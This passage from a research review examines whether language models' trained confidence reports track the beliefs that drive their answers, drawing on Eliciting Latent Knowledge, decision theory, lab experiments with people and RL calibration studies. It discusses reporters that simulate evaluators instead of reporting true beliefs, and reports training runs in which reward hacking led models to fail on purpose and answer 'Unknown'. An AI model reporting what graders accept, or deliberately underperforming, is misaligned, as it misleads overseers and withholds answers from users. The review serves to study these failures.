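That finding supports the idea that the report reflects a real signal inside the model, but it doesn't show that the same signal governs whether the model answers. If confidence training leaves most of the network unchanged, it may also leave an overconfident acting belief unchanged.

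Both accounts predict better calibration, so the test is whether the model's actions change too. Suppose training lowers a model's stated confidence from 95% to 60%. If the report and the action share an estimate, the model should also start to abstain more when errors are costly, even without being rewarded for abstaining. If they have drifted apart, its abstention rate should stay about the same. Artificially strengthening the internal signal behind the report should shift both the stated confidence and the decisions if they share an estimate, but only the stated confidence if they have drifted apart. The argument for drift also predicts a larger mismatch when the confidence update never reaches the answer tokens, while the argument from sharpness predicts a closer match in factual recall than in mathematics.

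### Eliciting latent knowledge

This worry predates confidence training. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a planned series of actions. Some plans would lead to a video of a safe diamond only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering, but people watching the video can't see it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report what it knows in such cases.

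The natural approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that this could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports it. The two give identical answers on the training cases, so they get identical scores. But if a plan hides a theft from the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator says the diamond is safe.

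Similarly, a model trained to report its confidence could either translate the acting belief or compute whatever number scores well. The human simulator is dangerous because it gives false answers when people can't check them. A confidence report that has drifted, however, may be more accurate than the acting belief, and would then serve a user better if they only want to know whether to trust the answer.

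In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a formal treatment of ELK, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the system considers most probable. They prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information always guesses right, so its honest answers are also truthful. Confidence reports matter mainly when the system can guess wrong. If its beliefs are overconfident, an honest report of them is inaccurate, and a reward for accuracy favors a dishonest report.

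Their main theorem concerns an evaluator whose feedback is perfect during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally on the training cases, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and real training methods do favor some systems, because they find some solutions more easily than others. But it rules out a guarantee of honesty based on training behavior alone, so a guarantee would need some other basis, such as which solution is simpler.

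Christiano and colleagues examined several arguments of that kind. A penalty on complexity should favor a translator over a human simulator, because a translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The dictionary may grow very long, though, if the predictor represents the world in an unfamiliar way. They found more promise in a penalty on computation, since a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But if the training questions are easy enough, simulating a human also takes little computation.

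These arguments apply only partly to confidence. There, the alternative to translation can be a rule of thumb, such as "long arithmetic problems usually go wrong", rather than a model of a person. Such a rule takes very little to store or compute. The case for honesty then depends on the internal signal being easy to read, as the results of Guo and colleagues suggest, and on it predicting correctness better than the rule of thumb.

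There is some evidence that a network can retain knowledge that its output contradicts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could usually still recover the right answer. Training had changed the models' output without erasing this information, and confidence reports can drift from beliefs only if that kind of separation is possible.

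### Noisy labels, biased labels and judges

So far we have assumed that the labels marking answers right or wrong are correct. Label errors distort reports differently depending on whether a model can predict them. Suppose a grader flips a random 10% of the labels. A report rewarded by a proper scoring rule then settles at $0.1 + 0.8p$ instead of the true probability $p$, so 90% becomes 82%, 60% becomes 58% and 10% becomes 18%. The reports move toward 50% but keep their order, and anyone who knows the error rate can undo the distortion. Modeling the grader gives a reporter no advantage here, because it can't predict which labels will be flipped.

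Suppose instead that the grader shares a popular misconception and marks answers that repeat it as correct. If such an answer has a 5% chance of being true but a 95% chance of being accepted, reporting 95% confidence scores best. More training data only makes the model more likely to report that number. Christiano and colleagues note that whenever human labelers make a mistake, training favors the simulator, which reproduces the mistake, over the translator, which is marked down for answering correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result: if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

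A judge's verdict depends on how convincing the model's response was, whether the judge is a person or another model. A confidence report trained on such verdicts therefore estimates the chance that the judge will accept the answer, which equals the chance that the answer is right only where the judge is reliable. Training on an answer key for a mathematics problem, or on the eventual result of an election, avoids this problem because those labels don't depend on the response. The same problem arises in confession training, where a judge may score a model's separate account of its own faults.

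Training on outcome labels removes the incentive to model a judge, but it doesn't make the report reflect the belief the model acts on. A biased judge can make reports inaccurate, but the argument for drift doesn't depend on this, since it assumed perfect labels at every step. Even a report trained on perfect outcome labels can be accurate without helping to predict how the model will act.

### Belief or preference?

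To measure drift, we have to infer the acting belief from choices, which also depend on preferences. Economists have known since the early days of decision theory that beliefs and preferences can be impossible to separate. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. A dollar is worth more to her if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. Her utility is state-dependent, meaning the value of a payoff varies with how the world turns out.

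Suppose she believes he has a 10% chance of recovering, and a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he does. If an experimenter pays her by the squared-error rule for her estimate of his chances, her best report is $0.3/(0.3+0.9)$, or 25%. The scoring rule is proper and she fully understands it, but her report combines her belief with the extra value she places on money if he recovers. A bet would mislead the experimenter in the same way.

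The problem is general. Let $\mu$ be someone's belief that an event will happen, with $u_1$ the utility of payoffs if it does and $u_0$ if it doesn't. Tsakas shows that any other belief $\tilde\mu$ strictly between 0 and 1 fits exactly the same choices if the utilities become

$$\tilde u_1 = \frac{\mu}{\tilde\mu}\,u_1, \qquad \tilde u_0 = \frac{1-\mu}{1-\tilde\mu}\,u_0.$$

The factors cancel when one multiplies each utility by its probability, so every bet keeps the same expected value.

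Suppose a model states 60% confidence but still answers when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. It may be acting on a belief of 95%, which gives answering an expected value of 0.75, in which case its report has drifted from the belief it acts on. Or it may be acting on the 60% it reports but giving errors much less weight than the prompt specifies, perhaps because earlier training favored attempting an answer. By the formula, a belief of 60% gives the same 0.75 if a right answer is worth about 1.58 and a wrong one loses only 0.5. The model's choices on this question can't distinguish between these explanations, which would need different corrections.

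Leonard Savage, whose theory derives beliefs from choices, conceded the point in a letter to the theorist Robert Aumann: "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Some theorists have replied that the problem hardly matters, because either description predicts the same choices. Tsakas answers that people often want to know someone's belief so they can use it themselves. An investor asks a property expert about future prices to decide what to buy, not to predict the expert's purchases. Users of a language model are in the investor's position, while an overseer who wants to predict the model's behavior has an aim closer to the theorists'.

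Yamin and colleagues work around the problem by testing belief reports without assuming a particular utility function. They let utility depend on the action and the true state, which covers state-dependent preferences, but not on the model's input. Without that restriction, one could explain any behavior by assigning a higher utility to answering one question and to declining the next, whatever the model believes.

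With the restriction, preferences can't explain every mismatch between reports and actions. One example is the model that states 60% on all 100 questions but, when allowed to abstain, answers exactly the 60 it knows. If it really had the same 60% belief about every question, it couldn't pick out those 60, however it valued right and wrong answers. Its actions depend on information that is missing from its reports, so the reports can't be its acting beliefs.

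A different kind of drift would pass these tests. A model might have acting beliefs of 70%, 80% and 95% on three groups of questions but report them as 40%, 50% and 60%. The reports keep the order of the beliefs and all the information in them. Once an observer knows the report, the action adds no information, and the model still answers more readily as the report rises. Yamin and colleagues test for these two properties, which, with only two possible states, depend on the order of the reports and not on their size. Calibration training would produce this kind of drift if it lowered an overconfident model's reports without changing its conduct. To detect it, a tester has to assume something about what the model values, for instance that it takes the points in the prompt at face value.

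Tsakas proposes a way to separate belief from preference with a weaker assumption. Suppose a husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. Once his state of health is settled, his wife no longer cares which he got, so her preferences don't distort her bets on that question. She says there is a 25% chance that he had the placebo if he recovers and a 56.25% chance if he doesn't. Weighted by her probabilities of recovery and non-recovery, these two numbers must average to the known 50%, so she must give recovery an overall chance of 20%. Bayes' rule then puts his chance of recovery on the placebo at $0.25 \times 0.20 / 0.50$, or 10%, which is the belief the experimenter wanted to measure.

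To try the same design on a language model, a tester could tell it that a hint supporting its answer was equally likely to have come from an expert or a random generator. The tester would then offer it bets on the source, first supposing that the answer is right and then supposing that it is wrong. The calculation would recover the acting belief only if the source mattered to the model's choices solely through the bets' payoffs and the model revised its probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

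## Experiments with people: do stated beliefs match choices

Economists have the same problem with people, because they can observe what someone reports and does but not the belief behind either. Their standard test uses a game played for money. Each player forecasts what the opponent will do, and the experimenter pays for the forecast's accuracy, usually by the squared-error rule. The experimenter then checks whether the player's action is the best response to that forecast, meaning the action that would earn the most on average if the forecast were correct.

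Manski and Neri (2013) used a game in which one player hides 10 dollars in box A or box B and the other looks for it. A seeker who says there is a 70% chance the money is in A should open A. The best-response rate is the share of choices that match the player's stated beliefs in this way. In *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, a survey of such experiments, Schotter and Trevino (2013) treat this match as the minimum requirement for a stated belief.

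The test is coarse because it only checks whether the report and the action fall on the same side of a threshold. A seeker who is 95% sure of A but states 55% passes every time. A high best-response rate therefore can't rule out drift in which reports keep their order but shrink toward 50%.

### How often people act on their forecasts

Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had pairs of subjects play a game with two actions, Red and Green, for 60 rounds and asked them to forecast their opponent's action in each round. About 75% of the subjects' actions were best responses to these forecasts. The experimenters also calculated what each subject would have believed from the opponent's past moves alone, for example by weighting all earlier moves equally or using only the last one. According to Schotter and Trevino, subjects best-responded to their own forecasts almost twice as often as to any of these calculated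 beliefs, so the forecasts contained information about the subjects' choices that the record of play did not.

Rates are somewhat lower in games with three actions per player. In Rey-Biel (2009), subjects played several such games once each. They chose the best response to their stated beliefs 69.4% of the time in games where the two players' payments always added up to the same total, and 64.9% of the time where the total varied. When the total varies, players who care about their joint earnings have a reason to depart from the selfish best response, which may explain part of the difference.

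In *Information and beliefs in a repeated normal-form game*, Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012) had subjects play one game repeatedly. They varied whether subjects kept the same partner, knew the partner's payoffs and saw the results of earlier rounds. On average, subjects chose the best response to their stated beliefs 63% of the time, but in the version closest to Nyarko and Schotter's experiment, the rate was at least as high as in that experiment. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* cites this study as evidence that feedback makes best responses more common.

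People's choices match their stated beliefs more often when they are more confident. Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2013), in *Beliefs and (In)Stability in Normal-Form Games*, showed subjects 12 games four times over two days, sometimes with the rows or columns rearranged, and gave no feedback. Choices matched stated beliefs about 62% of the time overall, but between 70% and 85% of the time when a subject assigned a probability above 85% to one of the opponent's actions.

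The lowest rate comes from *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008). Subjects played 14 three-action games once each and saw no results until the end. Some chose their actions in all 14 games before giving any forecasts, while others did both tasks game by game. On average, subjects did not choose the best response to their own forecasts in almost half of the games.

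*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) collects many of these rates and adds an experiment with four options. Raw rates are hard to compare because someone choosing at random would be consistent half the time with two options but only a quarter of the time with four. The last column below corrects for this by rescaling each rate so that random choice is 0% and perfect consistency is 100%.

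| Experiment | Options | Best-response rate | Distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 78% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Rey-Biel, constant total | 3 | 69.4% | 54% |
| Rey-Biel, variable total | 3 | 64.9% | 47% |
| Danz and colleagues | 3 | 63% | 45% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | 3 | 62% | 43% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, forecasts first | 3 | 59% | 39% |
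| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, overall | 3 | 52% | 28% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68.4% | 58% |

After the correction, Nyarko and Schotter's 75% is no longer better than Rey-Biel's 69.4%. Every rate is well above chance, so stated beliefs help predict what people will do. But even in simple games with money at stake, people often act against a forecast they have just written down.

Evidence from outside these games is more favorable. Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2013) asked members of an American survey panel to predict inflation. Later in the survey, the same people made ten choices between an investment whose payoff depended on inflation over the next year and one with a set payoff, which changed from question to question. The point where someone switched investments showed roughly what inflation rate they were acting on. Schotter and Trevino report that the predictions and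 choices were highly correlated, and that people who changed their prediction between surveys tended to change their choices to match. Most laboratory studies check for a mismatch at one moment, but this one followed the report and the action as both changed, which is necessary to test for drift.

### Why the mismatches occur

Some mismatches between stated beliefs and choices are deliberate. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) had pairs play a three-action game for 20 rounds. The pairs who settled into equilibrium, where neither player gains by switching alone, all contained a "teacher". This player kept choosing the equilibrium action for a while to change what the partner expected, even though it was a poor response to the teacher's own forecast. The forecast could still be sincere, because the teacher was trying to earn more in later rounds and the test counts only the current round's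 payoff.

Other mismatches may come from noise in the belief itself. Wolff and Folli give the example of someone who bets a colleague that their football team will win. During the conversation, the odds seem like 60:40. On the way home, the bettor remembers an injured striker and puts them at 33:67. The bettor has learned nothing new, but never had a settled estimate. In Wolff and Folli's model, a person holds a distribution of possible beliefs and draws one at random for each task, so the forecast and the choice use separate draws.

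Suppose there are two options and each draw has a probability $\varepsilon$ of pointing to the wrong one. The forecast and the choice agree when both draws are right or both are wrong, so the expected best-response rate is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 20\%$, this rate is 68%. So the report and the action can draw on exactly the same distribution of beliefs and still produce a rate in the range economists usually find.

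To test the model, Wolff and Folli gave 55 participants 24 tasks. In each task, a participant chose one of four labeled boxes and won 7 euros if a randomly selected person from an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. The best response was the box the participant thought was least popular. Before choosing, participants saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. Seeing more of these choices had essentially no effect on how often participants chose the best response overall. But when a participant's forecast agreed with the data about which box was least popular, the fitted best-response rate rose from about 74% with very little data to 81% with 360 observations. When the forecast contradicted the data, the rate fell from about 62% to 47%.

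According to the model, this happens because the data conflict with the participant's earlier opinion, which leaves the participant less certain. Careless forecasting could produce a similar pattern, because someone who enters a forecast without much thought and then chooses according to the data would also fail the test more often as the data became clearer. Two follow-up experiments help support the model. In one, participants who were asked for the same forecast again seven seconds later, with no new information, often gave a different answer. In the other, participants also rated their certainty, and uncertainty was again linked to inconsistency.

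Noise of this kind doesn't readily explain what Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found. They estimated the average belief that best explained the subjects' actions, allowing for some error in the choices, and did the same for the forecasts. The two averages should agree if both tasks drew on the same distribution of beliefs, but they differed significantly in most of the games. The forecasts also reflected deeper strategic thinking than the actions did. For instance, a subject might predict that the opponent will reason carefully about the game, then choose as if the opponent were picking at random.

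This is the closest human parallel to a report that is better than the belief behind the action. The subjects evidently reasoned about their opponents when the experimenter paid them for a forecast, but much of that reasoning didn't affect their choices. The result depends on the form of error the statistical model assumes, and the other experiments found more consistency between forecasts and choices. It still shows that paying people for good forecasts doesn't guarantee that they will act on them.

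### Hedging: obscure and obvious opportunities

Subjects may also hedge when the experimenter pays for both the forecast and the choice. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Belief elicitation in experiments*. They compared a version that paid for both tasks with a "hedging-proof" version that paid for only one, chosen at random. They doubled the exchange rate in the hedging-proof version to keep expected earnings the same.

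Their first experiment used a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. If the first mover doesn't cooperate, both players get 10 units. If both cooperate, each gets 14. If the first mover cooperates and the second doesn't, the first gets 7 and the second 17. A selfish first mover who doesn't mind risk should cooperate if the second mover is at least 3 in 7 (about 43%) likely to cooperate.

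Ten people took part in each session. Everyone first chose a move as second mover, then guessed how many of the nine others had cooperated in that role, and finally chose a move as first mover. The guess paid up to 15 units under a squared-error rule. Someone who cooperated as first mover could insure against betrayal by guessing too low, since the guess would then pay well when few others cooperated. This insurance might also lead cautious subjects to cooperate when they otherwise wouldn't. So if people hedge, then in the version that pays for both tasks, more first movers should cooperate, or those who do should guess lower.

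Neither happened. With 30 subjects in each version, 16 cooperated as first movers when both tasks paid and 17 when only one did. The cooperators' guesses averaged 6.13 and 6.18. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody mentioned hedging between the tasks, although about a quarter of the subjects in the version that paid for both said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce the risk on the guess itself. They cared about risk but either didn't notice the connection between the two payments or didn't bother with it.

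An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2008), ended at about this point. It added a variant that presented the decision as a financial investment, found no hedging there either, and concluded that hedging was not a serious problem. But the incentive to hedge was weak, because a subject with ordinary risk aversion would have gained from it only within a narrow range of beliefs.

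For the published paper, Blanco and colleagues added a game in which the hedge was as obvious as they could make it. Two players each choose X or Y. If they choose differently, the one who chose X gets 16 units and the one who chose Y gets 14. If they choose the same, both get nothing. Each player also guesses the other's choice and says how sure they are. A guess made with maximum certainty pays 15 if right and nothing if wrong. When both tasks pay, the total earnings are as follows.

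| Own choice and strong guess | Other plays X | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Play X, guess Y | 0 | 31 |
| Play Y, guess X | 29 | 0 |
| Play X, guess X (hedge) | 15 | 16 |
| Play Y, guess Y (hedge) | 14 | 15 |

Playing X and guessing X guarantees at least 15 units. If the other player is equally likely to choose either action, this hedge doesn't reduce average earnings. If the other player has a 60% chance of choosing X, the hedge earns 15.4 units on average, 2 fewer than the 17.4 from playing Y and guessing X.

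This time people responded to the opportunity to hedge. Of the 40 subjects who were paid for both tasks, 13 (32.5%) chose one of the two hedges, compared with 12 of 74 (16.2%) in the hedging-proof versions. The difference in choices is borderline significant (p = 0.058 or 0.048, depending on the test). The questionnaires are more convincing, since 15 of the 40 explained the hedging opportunity in their own words, compared with 2 of the 74.

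Some subjects who noticed the hedge didn't use it because they preferred the gamble. Others thought the hedge was so obvious that most people would play X and guess X, so they played Y and guessed X to profit from it. These subjects gave sincere forecasts, but paying for forecasts had changed the game they were forecasting, and counting only the hedges would miss this effect.

The hedging-proof version didn't remove every odd combination either. Much of what remained came from confusion or random choice, but a few subjects said they wanted to be right in exactly one task, whatever the opponent did, to guarantee a 50% chance of payment. That strategy makes sense for someone who dislikes not knowing the odds, but it is a poor one for anyone with a definite belief about the opponent. In another version, Blanco and colleagues let subjects make a "safe" guess, and hedging almost vanished. Many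 took the safe guess even though the hedge was better, perhaps because they stopped looking for other options once they found an easy way to avoid risk.

Armantier and Treich (2013) studied how stakes and hedging affect reports. Their subjects estimated the probabilities of 30 events whose true probabilities the experimenters could calculate. As Schotter and Trevino describe the results, squared-error payments drew the reports toward 50%, as expected from risk-averse people. When the payments were hypothetical, the reports were less biased but more scattered. Some subjects could also bet on the events, which shifted their reports in the direction expected from hedging, but by less than the theory predicts. So people respond only partly to such incentives, and their response depends heavily on whether they notice them.

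### When asking changes the choice

Asking for a belief can change behavior even if nobody hedges. Rutström and Wilcox (2009) had pairs repeatedly play a game in which each player chose between two actions. One player could win 19 units from one combination of actions and at most 1 from any other. One group gave forecasts and was paid based on their squared error, another named the action they expected without payment, and a third gave no forecasts. The paid forecasts changed how the player with the lopsided payoffs played, while the unpaid question made little difference.

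The change looks like faster learning. A statistical model that inferred beliefs from play did better from the first rounds when players were paid for forecasts, and players who gave no forecasts took about 20 rounds to catch up. Pęski and Stewart suggest that the cause may be more cognitive than financial, because having to work out a forecast may make people think about the opponent earlier. Schotter and Trevino caution that the result rests on one learning model, and that the other player's behavior didn't change.

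Other studies disagree on whether asking people for forecasts changes their choices, and in which direction. In games where people decide how much to contribute to a common fund, Croson (2000) found that asking for forecasts lowered contributions, Gächter and Renner (2010) found that paid forecasts raised them, and Wilcox and Feltovich (2000) found no significant effect. Nyarko and Schotter saw no effect on play in their game, and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects in theirs. But the best-response rate in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment was 59% when forecasts came first, against 52% overall, so reporting a forecast may have had a modest effect on the action.

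The accuracy of reports also depends on how the experimenter explains the payment. Hossain and Okui (2013) tested the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, on draws from an urn with known contents. Subjects' reports were closer to the true probabilities than under ordinary squared-error payments. But Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), whose study Pęski and Stewart summarize, found that subjects reported less accurate beliefs when the experimenter described the payments explicitly than when they were just told that honesty would maximize their expected earnings.

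So a rule that is proper in theory can do worse when people see how it works. A plausible reason is that people who see the details look for a report that scores better than their honest one, and miscalculate. But giving the simpler instruction is honest only if the rewards meet the no-hedging condition.

### From paid subjects to trained models

The best-response test can also be used on language models that choose whether to answer or abstain. The human results suggest that a tester should also measure how often the model's confidence and choice disagree before any confidence training, and how much its confidence changes when the same question is asked again. A model's responses also vary from one run to the next, so without these measurements the tester could mistake ordinary noise for drift.

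A person who has stated a forecast can't then choose as though nobody had asked. With a model, a tester can keep the question from directly influencing the choice by asking one copy for its confidence and giving the choice to another copy that never sees the question. But this doesn't undo confidence training, which may have changed the model's answers even in conversations where no one asks about confidence.

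The hedging rates carry over much less well, because people in the coordination game hedged to reduce their risk, whereas the main hazard in training is deliberate error. Blanco and colleagues show that, for people, this hazard depends heavily on noticing the opportunity, but a trained model doesn't need to notice it.

Reinforcement learning changes the model after each batch of responses, whereas paying a human subject doesn't change the subject in this way. Under the reward with a doubled Brier penalty, failing on purpose earns more than an honest attempt at hard questions. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses to such questions are wrong answers with almost no confidence, and that each update raises the odds of that kind of response by 5%. After about 94 updates, it will make up half of the responses, even if the model doesn't understand the scoring rule. But if the model never produces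 such a response, training can't reinforce it, so an available hedge can also go unused.

People get better at exploiting a flawed scoring rule with practice. Nelson and Bessler (1989) had subjects make 40 successive forecasts of a series of numbers. They paid some subjects under a proper scoring rule and others under a linear rule, which rewards putting all the probability on the most likely outcomes. Schotter and Trevino report that the two groups' forecasts didn't differ significantly over the first 15 rounds but did later on. An experiment of only 15 rounds would have made the linear rule look sound. Similarly, the absence of hedging early in a model's training is weak evidence about how the model will report by the end.

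## Training experiments: confidence rewarded with the answer or apart from it

Researchers can test whether a confidence reward changes a model's answers by training two copies of the model, one with the reward and one without. Damani and colleagues did this for RLCR with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One of their training sets came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs per question but left out one or both of the necessary ones for two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess.

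The copy trained only on correctness got 63.0% of the test questions right, with a calibration error of 0.37. The RLCR copy got 62.1% right, with a calibration error of 0.03. The first copy's Brier score was 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50, as one would expect from a model that writes 100% beside nearly every answer. RLCR lowered the Brier score to 0.21 and raised the AUROC to 0.69. Stating 62% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.24, so most of the improvement came from lowering the stated confidence to the overall success rate, and a smaller part came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

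Results in mathematics were similar. Accuracy was 72.7%, against 72.9% with correctness-only training, and calibration error was 0.10 against 0.26. The benefit shrank on unfamiliar material. On six other question sets, the model trained on HotpotQA had a high calibration error of 0.21, but the correctness-only copy had 0.46 and the untrained model 0.40.

RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence, and Damani and colleagues tested how much this analysis helps. When they told the trained model to skip it, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model rewarded only for correctness to write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration evidently came from the reward.

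They also had the model write several analyses of the same answer to see how much its reported confidence varied, and it usually varied little. They then added up the confidence the model gave to its different answers to one question. The total should not exceed 1, since only one answer can be right. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, where the model could report high confidence in contradictory answers.

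### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Damani and colleagues warned that some confidence rewards favor deliberate errors, but they didn't demonstrate the problem on an ordinary dataset when training answers and confidence together. Tan and colleagues did so by training Qwen 2.5 3B on four question sets under a range of rewards. They also ran fewer experiments on Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. When Qwen 2.5 3B was rewarded only for its confidence reports, its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four question sets.

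Adding a reward for correctness prevented this total collapse in only some cases. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B in percent. HotpotQA-Modified is the paper's version of HotpotQA, with two paragraphs removed at random, and DeepMath is a set of hard math problems.

| Questions | Correctness only | Brier weight 1 (RLCR) | Brier weight 2 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
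| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| HotpotQA, nothing removed | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| Big-Math, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The harm here is that the reward for the report changed the action. This isn't drift, because the report is accurate and matches what the model does.

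The incentive alone doesn't predict where this happens. With the doubled penalty, giving up earns more reward on average than answering when the chance of being right is below 50%. The correctness-only model got 53% of the easy DeepMath questions right, so a model that maximized its reward would have kept answering many of them, yet accuracy fell to zero. On hard Big-Math questions, where the correctness-only model got 32% right, giving up should often have earned more reward, but accuracy barely changed. Big-Math also contains many easy problems, on which the model got 95% right. Perhaps these kept the model answering, while on DeepMath it learned to give up on hard questions and then did the same on easier ones. Tan and colleagues leave the conditions for hacking to future work.

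Accuracy stayed roughly level under rewards that meet the no-hedging condition. On three of the four sets, all of these rewards kept Qwen 2.5 3B within about 2.5 points of its accuracy under correctness-only training. On the fourth, DeepMath, the unscaled average of abstention penalties, which punishes confident errors without limit, cut accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy questions and from 42% to 29% on hard ones. Another reward that heavily penalizes overconfidence lowered accuracy by about three points. Neither reward gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly, so training evidently can fall short of the optimum even when that optimum is safe. Results for the other two models largely matched the theory, although Qwen 3 4B produced many badly formatted responses on DeepMath, which distorted its accuracy and calibration.

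Tan and colleagues also varied which mistakes the safe rewards penalized more. In most settings, models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence less stated higher confidence than models trained with rewards that penalized it more. On Big-Math, these models answered about equally well, so the choice of reward could change their stated confidence with little effect on the quality of their answers.

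### Splitting the signal

Ma and colleagues attribute the trouble with joint training to a conflict they proved between accuracy and calibration updates in an overconfident model. That conflict can slow or divert training, but it doesn't make the two goals incompatible. Some step still improves both unless the updates point in exactly opposite directions, and RLCR's reward is highest when the model gives the best answer and reports its confidence truthfully.

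Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), therefore rewards the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately. If the model gives a wrong answer with a well-judged confidence of 20%, training makes the reasoning less likely and the 20% report more likely.

Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time, and the confidence target gives equal weight to the outcome and this success rate. The target is then 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. Including the success rate makes the target less noisy, because it no longer jumps between 0 and 100%. The target still depends on the outcome, so the model still has a reason to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

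Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, so its advantage was mostly in accuracy. When they merged the two signals but kept the rest of DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled to 0.258. Dropping the success rate from the target lowered accuracy by about two points, and dropping the individual outcome raised the calibration error to 0.209. On programming tasks, DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and reduced the average calibration error from 0.287 to 0.175.

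### How much accuracy does a joint reward cost?

Several later papers reran these methods while testing their own. They include *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). The table gives average accuracy on mathematics, in percent. Each study used its own mix of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

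| Study | Model | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9 | 72.7 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60.4 | 56.5 | 60.8 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 63.8 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6 | 66.0 | – |
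| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | 59.5 | 52.1 | – |

RLCR's effect on the same starting model ranges from a gain of about one point to a loss of about ten. DCPO lost five points in one retest and gained slightly in the others. Some of this variation is noise, since the benchmarks include the AIME, a competition with only 30 problems a year.

Asking a model to state its confidence also lowers accuracy on its own. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the correctness-only model got 60.4% right when it simply answered and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. Ni and colleagues found a similar drop, from 63.8% to 60.2%. Compared with the correctness-only model when it also states its confidence, RLCR loses only about one point in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but still more than six in Ni and colleagues'. Joint training can evidently hurt accuracy, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the setup.

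### Good calibration from improper rewards

DCPO scores confidence by its absolute distance from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues note. Mixing the success rate into the target doesn't fix this. On the question with a 60% success rate, a model that can't tell whether its attempt succeeded still scores better by reporting 80% (an average distance of 0.20) than by reporting a truthful 60% (0.24). The trained models were nevertheless fairly well calibrated.

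The reward that Lee and Lee propose instead favors understated confidence. Their model states one confidence level during its reasoning and another with its answer. Training adds two penalties to the RLCR reward, one for a gap between these numbers when the answer is right and one for high confidence during the reasoning when the answer is wrong. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the true chance of a right answer is 60%, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48% with its answer.

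Even so, Qwen3-8B trained this way had a lower calibration error than it did under RLCR, both in mathematics (0.15 against 0.16) and on unfamiliar subjects (0.17 against 0.22). Trained models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so a reward that favors understatement may cancel part of that error. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that the training rewarded the model for reporting its best estimate.

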